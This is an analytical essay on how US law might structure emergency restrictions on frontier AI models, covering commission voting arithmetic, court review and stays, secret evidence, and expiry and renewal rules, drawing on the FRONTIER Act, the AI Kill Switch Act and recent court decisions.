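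On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) covers both decisions, and Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey’s Executor but Preserves the Fed’s Independence* recounts the President's attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. Copying the Fed's structure for an agency founded in 2027 to supervise AI companies would be risky. In an interim order of May 2025, the Court had linked the Fed's special position to its unusual, partly private structure and its descent from the country's first national banks, a history the new agency would lack.

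Congress can still require several votes, technical qualifications and published reasons. The President could fire members over their votes, but would have to do it openly. Members of a panel that only gives advice might also keep some protection from removal, since the panel arguably exercises no executive power. A panel with a veto would have a weaker claim. Using private verifiers would also partly address the problem, because the President cannot fire them, although the Commerce Department would control their licences.

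The wording of the voting rule also becomes more important. Suppose a commission has five seats, and the law requires four votes to restrict a model. A President who opposed a restriction could fire two members and leave their seats empty, leaving too few to reach four votes. If the law instead required four fifths of the members in office, a President who wanted a restriction could fire its two opponents and rely on the other three. A fixed number of votes makes it harder to force an activation but easier to block one. Naming a deputy for each seat in advance would help, though the President might be able to remove the deputies too.

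### The arithmetic of five votes

Suppose each of five members recognizes a real danger 80 percent of the time and wrongly sees one in a harmless model 10 percent of the time, and that they judge independently. If the model is dangerous, the chance that at least three vote to restrict it is the sum of the chances of exactly three, four and five votes:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

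The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three members vote yes, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four do. Replacing 0.8 with 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.9 gives the chance that the members restrict a harmless model.

| Votes required | Dangerous models restricted | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 41% |
| 2 | 99% | 8% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

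A simple majority catches more of the dangerous models and restricts fewer of the harmless ones than a single member deciding alone. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false activations, but it misses two thirds of the dangerous models, far more than a single member would miss.

The best number of votes depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm a missed or false activation does. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, raising the requirement from three votes to four spares about eight harmless models but misses about four more dangerous ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed activation does less than about twice the harm of a false one. Lowering the requirement from three votes to two catches about one more dangerous model but restricts about 71 more harmless ones, so a missed activation would have to be about 70 times as harmful as a false one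 to justify it.

Three votes are therefore the best choice across a wide range. In the earlier example, a suspension cost $2 billion and prevented $50 billion of damage if the model was dangerous. A missed activation then loses a net $48 billion, 24 times the cost of a false activation, so a simple majority is clearly best. A larger majority would make sense for a restriction whose costs were closer to its benefits.

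### When five votes amount to one

These figures depend on the members making mistakes independently. If all five read the same evaluation and follow its result, they will all be right or all be wrong. If that evaluation flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones, the commission will restrict those same percentages, whether the law requires one vote or five.

Partial dependence among members also greatly weakens a voting rule. Suppose the members adopt the result of a shared evaluation in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. A three-vote rule then catches 87 percent of dangerous models and restricts 5.4 percent of harmless ones. Requiring unanimity catches only 56 percent of dangerous models and still restricts 5 percent of harmless ones. It prevents few additional false activations because most of them come from the shared evaluation, and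 no voting rule can remove those.

The EU panel shows why the formula shouldn't be taken literally. If 60 experts voted independently with these error rates, a majority would almost never be wrong. But the experts will probably read many of the same documents, and they depend on the AI Office to get confidential ones from developers.

A drafter can make the votes more independent. Two members could receive results from one test team while two others receive results from a second team, and each could record a provisional judgment before seeing anyone else's. The members would still have to share the evidence before the final vote, because one may have noticed something the others should know. Comparing the provisional judgments with the final votes would show whether new evidence changed members' minds or they just followed the chair.

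Members who answer to one government have a similar problem, but better testing cannot solve it. If a President can fire all five commissioners, they may all vote no when the President wants to protect a company and yes when the President wants to punish it, whatever they believe about the danger. The vote could then look like the considered judgment of five people when it was one person's decision.

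The EU spreads panel seats across countries to reduce national influence. At least four fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any of these countries. Even if all the other seats went to a single outside country, a majority of a full panel would have to include people from at least eight countries. Members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. In the United States, Congress could reserve some seats for people recommended by the opposition party, but after *Slaughter* the President could probably still dismiss them. Votes from people outside a single government's control would be more independent, which is one reason to require consent among states.

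### The case for and against a supermajority

Supporters of a supermajority can accept that it misses more dangers when every member is honest. They worry mostly about a dishonest or partisan member. In the next table, four members have the same error rates as before, and the fifth decides how to vote before seeing any evidence.

| Votes required | Dangerous models restricted if one member always votes no | Harmless models restricted if one member always votes yes |
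|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 41% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.01% |

With a simple majority, one member with a grudge raises the rate of false activation from 0.9 to 5.2 percent. With a four-vote rule, the rate is 0.4 percent even with such a member. If the members come from different parties, a supermajority also prevents any one party from restricting a company alone, which should make the order easier to defend to the public and the company's employees. Some legislators may accept a strong reserve power only on that condition, and requiring four votes protects the public better than having the bill fail over a three-vote threshold.

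The main objection, from the same table, is that under a four-vote rule, one member who always votes no reduces detection from 74 to 41 percent, and two make a restriction impossible. A company that wants to prevent an order has to win over three members under a simple majority, two under a four-vote rule, and only one under unanimity. If a suspension would cost it $2 billion, the company has a strong incentive to try. It could do so without bribing anyone, by briefing a wavering member more often than the others, funding research that favors its position, or letting it be known that it hires former officials.

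A blocking minority of two can also demand a weaker order, or a favour on an unrelated matter, in return for its votes. Responsibility for a disaster becomes harder to assign too, because the three members who voted yes can blame the two who voted no, who can reply that the evidence was incomplete. Publishing each member's vote and reasons would help, since the public could then compare the reasons with what happened.

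A supermajority is hardest to justify when delay is dangerous, because it lowers detection and makes obstruction easier. The case for it is strongest if the restriction is severe and the evidence might be politically tainted. A sensible compromise is to require more votes for more severe restrictions. Three of five might be enough to stop unvetted users from doing cyber work with a model, while a complete shutdown would need four. The EU panel follows the same principle, requiring a third of its members to authorize an information request and a majority to issue an alert. A legislature can also raise the required majority each time officials renew a restriction.

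The law should provide a substitute for any member who abstains because of a conflict of interest. If a member who owns shares in the developer steps aside and isn't replaced, a requirement of four votes out of five means the other four must all agree, and detection falls to 41 percent. The company's critics will then have a reason to let the member vote despite the conflict.

### One officer first, then a vote

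A commission might not assemble in time to stop a breach as fast as the one at Hugging Face. A drafter can let one officer impose a short restriction immediately and require the commission to vote on whether to continue it. If the officer is wrong, the restriction then lasts days instead of months, and the commission doesn't have to decide before anyone has examined the evidence.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce issues both the provisional order and the final one. The final order has stricter requirements, which is an improvement on a single decision. But a Secretary who issued the provisional order out of spite in the first week would probably feel the same way in the sixth, and one who issued it by mistake might not want to admit the error. Having a commission make the second decision would address both problems.

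Suppose the officer is as accurate as a single commissioner and reviews all 1,000 models from the earlier example. The officer would halt 16 of the 20 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 harmless ones. If the commission then voted by simple majority on independent evidence, it would uphold about 15 of the 16 correct halts and lift all but about one of the 98 mistaken ones.

The officer misses four dangerous models, and these stay on sale if the commission can vote only on cases the officer has started. The commission should therefore also be able to act on its own. If it reviewed all 1,000 models, it would catch about 19 of the 20 dangerous ones but also restrict about eight harmless ones. The officer's 98 mistaken halts may also be too many, even if each lasts only a few days. Requiring a listed warning incident or a failed test before the officer can act would reduce that number.

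The first restriction should last as long as an independent test takes. If the commission votes after three days, it might have only the evidence that persuaded the officer, and its vote would add little. A three-week test could justify a first restriction of about 25 days, but that is a long time to leave a harmless model under one person's order. For long tests, the commission could vote early on whether the officer's reasons justify waiting for the result, then vote again when the result arrives. The officer also shouldn't be able to avoid the vote by issuing one short order after another. The FRONTIER Act bars the Secretary from repeating a provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

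The drafter must also decide what happens if the commission fails to vote. If the order lapses, its opponents can end it by staying away from the meeting, and if it continues, its supporters can extend it the same way. To prevent this, the law could let members vote remotely and, once the deadline has passed, let those who take part decide by simple majority.

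## Providing for appeals and court review

A commission can correct one officer's mistake, but it belongs to the same government that restricted the model, and after *Slaughter* the President could probably fire the commissioners. Federal judges are harder to pressure because they hold their posts for life. But they know less about AI than the officials they review, and may take months to rule on an order that officials issued in a day.

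### Three grounds for a challenge

A court may overturn an order if a company shows that the law did not give the official the power to issue it, that the evidence does not support the finding, or that the official skipped a required step. Anthropic won on all three grounds against the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026 and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The judge's reasons are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026).

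The statute behind the label covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. The judge read the statute as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly refused certain contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported the wider ban on contractors.

The evidence was mainly a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic's staff explained that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

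Defense Secretary Hegseth also had to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from the under secretary for research, Emil Michael, who was then negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic.

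A court can overlook a procedural mistake that clearly made no difference. Here the judge could not rule out that Hegseth would have changed his mind with fuller information, so the court did not overlook the mistakes. A mistake in any step that an activation rule requires could therefore make a sound order fail in court, so a drafter should include only steps that improve the decision. Requiring a written discussion of milder measures would be worth that risk, but neither House bill does so.

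A single trial judge issued the ruling under a procurement law, and a higher court could reverse it. But the principles it applies extend well beyond procurement, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside most federal agency decisions on the same grounds.

### How far Congress can grant a power in advance

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, which limits how much of that power Congress can hand to officials. In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court allowed such a grant if Congress gives the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. The case concerned a law that let the President change a tariff after finding that it did not equalize production costs at home and abroad. Like an activation rule, that law made a government measure depend on a later finding.

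The Court has very rarely struck down a law for lacking such a principle. One example is *Panama Refining v. Ryan* (1935). The law in that case was in effect an activation rule without a trigger, because it let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond state quotas but did not specify when he should do so.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court voted 6–3 to uphold a system of charges on telecommunications companies that pays for affordable service in rural and poor areas. The challengers wanted Congress to set a rate or a numerical cap, but the Court held that describing the fund's purpose and limits in words was enough. The "material risk" in the FRONTIER Act therefore probably doesn't need a percentage to be constitutional, although a percentage would make the bill easier to apply. The AI Kill Switch Act also names a trigger and requires a proportionate response.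 Its most open-ended provision lets the Secretary of Homeland Security rewrite each year which companies and systems it covers, using any factor the Secretary considers relevant.

A court is more likely to read the power narrowly than to strike it down. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize the President to impose tariffs, even though it lets him "regulate" imports in an emergency. The Court did not decide whether Congress could grant that power. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it gives officials a power of vast economic importance.

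Suspending a leading AI model might well count as such a power. The FRONTIER Act names suspension of development, deployment and internal use. The Kill Switch Act authorizes "action proportionate to" the incident, but its examples concern running a system and access to it. If the Secretary ordered a company to stop training a successor, the company could argue that Congress had not clearly authorized this. A drafter should therefore list every kind of restriction that officials might need, including the severe ones.

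### Review before an order takes effect

A hearing before the order can prevent a mistake from doing harm. In the Pentagon case, a short meeting might have cleared up the misunderstanding about how Anthropic's model worked. But a hearing takes time, and it warns anyone who might copy the model or hurry to exploit it.

American courts generally require the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away something the Constitution protects, unless the matter is urgent. They weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with added procedure, and the government's interest in avoiding that procedure. For example, officials may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because the group could otherwise move it.

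On 18 August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington applied this rule to Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, that decision requires the government to notify the company, disclose the unclassified material it plans to use and allow a written reply, unless it shows a particular need for speed. A general reference to national security is not enough. For the House bills, the Hesai decision matters more than the California ruling because both bills send challenges to courts in Washington that follow the Hesai decision.

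The FRONTIER Act largely matches the rule. The Secretary of Commerce must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard before issuing a provisional order. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and soon afterwards offer the chance to fix the problem. The Kill Switch Act has no such step, but the constitutional duty would still apply. If the Secretary of Homeland Security used the Act without notice over an incident from a year earlier, a court would probably ask why the Secretary could not have given notice first.

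### Two timelines for appeal

The Kill Switch Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives a company two days to ask for reconsideration and two months to go to court.

| Time after the order | What happens under the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The order is in force, and the company must comply as soon as practicable |
| Within 48 hours | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
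| Within 5 days of that request (day 7 at the latest) | The Secretary answers; silence counts as refusal |
| Within 60 days | The company may petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| No date set | The court rules |

The bill does not clearly require a company to ask for reconsideration before going to court, so a company could probably petition on the first day. The bill treats silence as refusal, which stops the Secretary from keeping the company waiting for an answer. But the order has no expiry date, so it stays in force if the Secretary ignores the request.

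The bill also doesn't set a standard of review, so the court would presumably apply the general standard in the Administrative Procedure Act. Appeals courts do not normally hear witnesses, and the bill doesn't provide for an earlier hearing, so the judges might have little to review except the department's own papers.

The FRONTIER Act, also pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, provides for a hearing within the Commerce Department before any court case. The table gives the latest possible dates.

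| Day | What happens under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for an expedited hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided, within 30 days of the application |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| Once a final order exists | The developer may sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days |
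| 135 | The final order lapses, 90 days after its issue, unless the Secretary renews it |
| 30 days after judgment | Last day to appeal to the D.C. Circuit |

A developer that applies quickly can shorten the wait. If it applies on day 1, the Secretary must answer by day 31, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the answer. Under this bill, the Secretary cannot issue a final order while an application is unanswered, so the department has a good reason to meet its deadline.

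The hearing has limited independence because the Secretary, who must show "adequate evidence", also makes the decision and may choose the officer who runs the hearing. Using a hearing officer from another department would be an easy improvement.

The bill's largest gap is that no court may review a provisional order until a final order exists. If the Secretary suspended a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse, there might never be a final order, and the developer might never get a ruling. The summary by Rep. Trahan's office mentions court review but not this limit.

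An exception covers claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. It does not clearly cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish a critic, which is the free-speech claim that Anthropic won against the Pentagon. *Webster v. Doe* (1988) requires Congress to be clear when it bars courts from hearing constitutional claims, so a judge might read the exception broadly. It would be safer to let courts hear any constitutional challenge to a provisional order immediately.

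The developer has to sue to contest a final order. It cannot ignore the order and wait until the government seeks a penalty to argue that the order was invalid.

### Stays

A stay is a court order that suspends a decision while judges consider whether it is lawful. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), they weigh how likely the challenger is to win, whether the challenger would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and the public interest. A preliminary injunction, which temporarily forbids officials to enforce a decision, serves much the same purpose. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* covers an injunction in the Pentagon case that protected Anthropic's business during the months before the final ruling.

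Neither bill provides an automatic stay, which would let any developer lift an order by filing a lawsuit. Suppose a suspension costs $20 million a day and a judge needs 15 days to decide whether to stay it, so leaving the order in force costs $300 million. Suppose also that a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of causing a $50 billion loss in those 15 days. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 27 percent, as after one flag in the earlier example, lifting the order has an expected cost of $675 million, and leaving it in force is better. If that chance is 10 percent, the expected cost is $250 million, and lifting the order is better. A judge who has seen the evidence can tell these cases apart, at least roughly, but an automatic stay would lift the order in both.

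The FRONTIER Act makes a stay, or temporary suspension of an order, harder to get than it should be. The district court may stay a final order "only if the court determines that" it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this requires the developer to win its case before it can get a stay, when it would no longer need one. The bill could instead allow a stay when the order is probably unlawful and the judge has considered the danger of suspending the order.

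### Deference and secret evidence

Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what a law means instead of deferring to officials, so a court would choose its own reading of "imminent" in the FRONTIER Act. Judges still defer considerably to officials on facts and forecasts, especially about security and technology. The "arbitrary and capricious" standard tests whether a decision was reasonable and properly explained, so a judge may uphold an order that they would not have issued.

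The Pentagon asked the court for the greatest possible deference, arguing that it specialised in predicting supply-chain risk. The judge found that the designation failed even with that deference. But its central error was easy to check, because it concerned whether Anthropic could reach an installed model. A forecast that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon is much harder to disprove, and a judge faced with two credible experts who disagree will probably side with the official.

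Courts are better at noticing when a stated reason does not fit the official's conduct. Three days before the Pentagon announced its measures, Hegseth threatened to use another law to declare Anthropic essential to national security. The memorandum meant to justify the announcement appeared one business day after it. The day after the designation became final, Michael told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. The judge concluded that the security rationale appeared to be a pretext. Court review gives less protection against a more careful official, who would leave less evidence of abuse.

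An official can decide before collecting the evidence and still be acting in good faith. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted a decision by an official who had already shown a preference, partly because his agency had spent six weeks reconsidering it. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order would allow about as much time, but a court would still look for evidence that officials had used it to test their first view.

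Secrecy makes appeals and court review harder. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security argued that the department could have ended speculation about its motives by explaining the threat and the steps needed to remove it. Some evidence does need protection, such as an informant's name or a working attack method, but officials can overstate that need. In the Pentagon case, the statute allowed officials to limit disclosure, yet the government then filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

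At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied". The bill doesn't exempt classified material from this requirement, although it provides for redactions in published orders and a classified annex for Congress. This is generous to developers, but an intelligence agency might withhold a vital warning from Commerce because the developer would get to see it. The Kill Switch Act has no disclosure rule.

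A drafter could require an unclassified summary for the company and full access to the classified evidence for a few of its lawyers or staff with security clearance. This is practical for some developers, since Anthropic already held a Top Secret facility clearance when the Pentagon designated it. Britain uses special advocates, cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party, but generally cannot discuss the case with that party after seeing it. They can challenge a weak source but may not know which technical questions to ask.

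### The Legion lawsuit and orders that end early

Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes software for litigators, filed the only known lawsuit against the June order in the federal district court in Washington. The company described the harm from losing Fable 5 as "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

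MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion, besides disputing Commerce's authority, claimed a contractual right to use the model. Harvard Law Review notes that Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials". Congress has barred the President from using emergency economic powers to restrict such materials. Legion signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

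*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms that Legion dropped the case once Commerce lifted the order and access returned. Commerce could therefore use the same legal theory again.

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so they can dismiss a challenge to an order once the order ends. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his case after the government removed him from the No Fly List, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back. Courts may also hear a dispute that ends too quickly for them to rule on it and is likely to recur for the same party. Legion might have tried either argument, but a small company has little reason to pay lawyers for a ruling that would mostly help others.

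Even if a developer challenges an order, the order may expire before the court rules. The Pentagon case took six months from the first measures to the final ruling, while a FRONTIER Act order can last at most 135 days without renewal. The bill directs courts to act quickly but sets no deadline for a judgment. It could be amended to require a ruling on a stay within 10 days and to let the developer seek a decision on the order's legality even after it ends. A late ruling would not recover the developer's lost sales, since neither bill's emergency provisions offer compensation, but it would clarify the limits of the Secretary's authority for the next Secretary.

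### People affected by an order who cannot appeal

Under the Kill Switch Act, only the company that receives the order may ask for reconsideration or petition the court. The company must tell its users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them, but users have no right to object. The FRONTIER Act gives a hearing only to the developer. Its section on courts doesn't specify who may sue, so a customer might be able to challenge a final order if it showed a concrete injury and an interest that the law protects.

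The FRONTIER Act also binds anyone who knows of an order and helps the developer continue the restricted activity. A cloud company that hosts the model could face the same daily penalties as the developer but could not apply for the hearing.

A developer will not always defend its customers' interests. Anthropic sued the Pentagon but chose to negotiate over the June order. When Legion sued, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working on a solution. A developer that needs officials' goodwill for its next release may accept a long suspension that a hospital or small business could not survive.

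But if every customer could sue, restricting a popular model might lead to thousands of cases and overwhelm the officials dealing with the danger. It would be better to let users apply for a hardship exemption, get an answer within a few days, and choose a common representative to take part in the developer's case. A hospital, for example, could then keep using the model for a narrow purpose under supervision while the order remained in force for everyone else.

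People who fear that officials will act too late also have few grounds to sue. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), judges presume that they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, and both bills say only that the Secretary "may" issue an order. If a verifier reported an imminent catastrophe and the Secretary did nothing, that inaction would be hard to challenge in court. A legal duty to answer the verifier by a deadline would change this, because courts can compel an official to make a decision that the law requires, though they cannot dictate what the official decides.

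## Setting expiry, renewal and the conditions for lifting

A court reviews an order only if someone sues, and even a lawful order can stay in force after the reasons for it have gone. The drafter therefore has to specify in the rule how orders end. The rule can set an expiry date for each order, or for the power to issue orders, so that Congress must vote to keep that power. It can also require the invoker to lift an order once the developer meets stated conditions.

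| Ending | Example | What happens if nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date on the order | A suspension lapses after 90 days | The model goes back on sale | The danger may remain |
| Date on the power | The emergency section of a law expires after five years | Officials can issue no more orders | Congress may renew it without a serious review, or fail to renew it because of an unrelated quarrel |
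| Conditions for lifting | A suspension ends when two test teams fail to get past the repaired safeguards | The restriction stays | Officials may be slow to accept that the developer has met them |

An expiry date can force a review of a power, but it also gives the power's supporters an urgent reason to skip one. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the US government monitor foreigners abroad who use American communication services, has such a date. According to a notice from House Republican leaders, EIN Presswire's *The Leader's Floor Lookout* (2026), Congress attached 56 reforms when it renewed the power in 2024. In April 2026, shortly before the next expiry, the same leaders proposed an 18-month extension with no changes and warned that a lapse would endanger the country.

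Neither House bill of July 2026 sets an expiry date for the power itself. Adding one to the FRONTIER Act would be complicated, because the section that creates the power also bars officials from restricting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. If the whole section expired, officials could go back to using export-control letters, but if only the power expired and the ban remained, no federal official could restrict a model on that ground.

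Officials do turn to another law when one expires. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists six emergencies that presidents declared between 1983 and 2001 to keep export-control regulations in effect after the statute authorizing them had lapsed. The last was still in force in June 2026, although Congress had passed a new export-control statute in 2018.

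### Time limits in the two bills

Under Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, a provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final order at most 90. To renew a final order, the Secretary of Commerce must make a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". The Secretary must publish each renewal, and the developer can challenge it in court like any other final order. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, and the same Secretary makes the finding each time. Counting the 45-day provisional order, three renewals could keep restrictions in place for more than a year.

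Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets no expiry date, renewal procedure or conditions for lifting an order. A company that finishes its repair on day 70 has missed the deadlines for reconsideration and court review, and the bill gives it no other formal way to ask for the order to end. The company could argue that the order is no longer proportionate, but the bill measures proportionality against the incident, and fixing the cause afterwards doesn't make the incident less serious.

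An expiry date protects against officials who neglect or don't want to end an order, but it does little about short misuse. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so it would have fitted within the FRONTIER Act's first 45 days. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could suspend a model in the week of its launch and let the order lapse on day 45. The bill requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, not provisional ones, so customers might never learn the reasons unless the developer or a member of Congress released them. Notice, written reasons and a quick hearing protect against that kind of abuse.

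### Conditions that oblige officials to lift an order

Every order under the FRONTIER Act must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order, wholly or in part, if the developer has met the criteria or if the restricted activity would not present an imminent catastrophic risk without the order. The summary by Rep. Trahan's office describes the second condition as the risk having "passed", but the bill's wording is more precise. A month without harm while nobody can use a model is poor evidence that the model is safe.

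The developer may apply at any time for the order to end, and the Secretary must answer in writing within 14 days. The Secretary can quickly reject repeat applications that rest on no new facts. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic could have applied on the 12th and received an answer by the 26th. Commerce readmitted the first users on the 26th, so the application might not have saved any time. The larger benefit would have been a written statement of what Anthropic had to fix.

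Because either ground is enough, badly written criteria could force the Secretary to lift an order too early. Imagine an order that ends when the developer blocks one reported jailbreak. The developer blocks it, and a week later testers find another that works just as well. The Secretary must lift the order and start again with a new one. Criteria should therefore describe the result that officials want, as in this invented clause:

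> The Secretary shall lift this order within seven days after two outside teams, each with full access to the model for three weeks, report that they could not obtain working attack code from it. The teams shall choose their own methods. The Secretary shall appoint them within five days of the developer's request.

Letting the teams choose their methods makes it harder for the developer to train the model against a known list of prompts. Without the deadline for appointing the teams, an official could prolong the order by never starting the test.

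The other ground for lifting an order protects the developer. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had gone, even if the Secretary's criteria demanded staff and computing power, both of which Anthropic promised the government in June.

An order under the bill also covers modified versions of the model, unless the order says otherwise, and later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. This stops a developer from selling the same system under a new name. But a model that the developer repairs by retraining is also a modified version, so it stays off the market until the Secretary acts.

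### Rising majorities

The same person decides on every renewal under the FRONTIER Act. In 2004, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that the legislature should decide instead, and that extensions should become harder to get over time. He was writing about detaining suspects without the usual evidence after a terrorist attack. Under his proposal, the executive could act alone for a week, or for two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent of the votes, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

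Almost every legislator will support emergency powers just after an attack, so Ackerman saw little point in demanding a large majority then. The danger comes later, when the public gets used to the powers and the governing party finds them useful at elections. Ackerman's follow-up essay, *This Is Not a War* (2004), describes the harm as "permanent and broad-scale destruction of fundamental rights". If each renewal needs a larger majority than the last, smaller and smaller minorities can block it. This rule may also restrain the executive from the start, since a President who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers carefully.

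In the following example, support starts at 75 percent and falls by five points at each vote, and every extension lasts two months.

| Vote | Support | Needed under rising majorities | Rising majorities | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | More than 50% | Extended | Extended |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | Extended | Extended |
| 3 | 65% | 70% | Ends | Extended |
| 4 | 60% | – | – | Extended |
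| 5 | 55% | – | – | Extended |
| 6 | 50% | – | – | Ends |

If each extension needs a larger majority than the last, the power ends after two extensions, four months from the first vote. With simple majorities, the legislature can extend it five times, and it ends after ten months. Under the rising-majority rule, 65 percent of the legislature still wants the power when it ends at the third vote.

A legislature can only use its votes well if it knows what the executive has been doing. Ackerman therefore wanted the opposition to hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all the documents. Once an emergency had lapsed, the majority needed to declare a new one would fall by a step every two months, back towards one half.

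In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) objected to Ackerman's project as a whole, which they placed in a period of "talk of leaving the Constitution behind" in times of danger. The paper calls his proposal brave, but counts it among the "elaborate superstructures" with which scholars have tried to reconcile emergency action with an undistorted Constitution, a task it likens to squaring the circle. It also points out that the design assumes traumas like September 11 will happen often.

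Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet had suggested having no emergency procedure. They thought officials in a true crisis might do better to break the law openly and ask the public to forgive them afterwards, because the courts would then create no lasting precedent. Ackerman answered that officials who had come to see breaking the law as a virtue might not stop.

Much of this criticism concerns people held without trial, and it has less force when a company temporarily cannot sell one product. But officials may still be tempted to treat moderate problems as emergencies if they have a ready-made procedure, a risk Ackerman conceded. The government acted on AI in June without any procedure, though, so the lack of one does little to restrain it.

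The harder problem is that Ackerman's design assumes the need for the power fades. That is reasonable for the panic after an attack, but a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon can still do so in month eight, when the restriction would need 80 percent of the votes to continue. The developer could then end it by winning over just over a fifth of the members. Congress also couldn't vote on every suspended model every two months, and it couldn't protect the higher majorities by ordinary statute, because a later Congress could repeal them by simple majority if the President agreed. Rising majorities make more sense for a sweeping restriction, such as a halt to all training above a certain size, than for an order against one model.

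### Half a century of yearly renewals

American emergency law already uses expiry dates. In 1973, Becky Little recounts, a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, including a banking emergency that Franklin Roosevelt had declared in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that emergencies under the Act end after a year unless the President issues a renewal notice.

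Presidents nearly always renew emergencies, at least those they still find useful. The Brennan Center for Justice lists 91 emergencies declared by 24 June 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed at least 47 of them within the previous year. Of those 47, 24 began before 2016, and the oldest, concerning Iran, dates from 1979. The Preamble's title puts the number in force at 48. In 2019 it was 34, according to a Senate report cited in FAS's *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”*. President Obama ended the substantive provisions of one emergency about Iraq in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it again in May 2026.

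The 1976 Act let Congress end an emergency without the President's signature, through a resolution of both chambers. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes how the Supreme Court removed this power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional. Congress must now pass a measure that the President can veto, and needs two thirds of each chamber to override the veto. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Congress voted twice to end it, and Trump vetoed both resolutions, according to POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*. Congress has ended only one emergency on the Brennan Center's list, the one over COVID-19, in April 2023.

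In the example of falling support, this arrangement would keep the emergency going far longer than either voting rule. If a President vetoed every attempt to end it, Congress could not override the veto until the tenth vote, when support would be down to 30 percent. That vote would come 18 months after the first, compared with four months under rising majorities.

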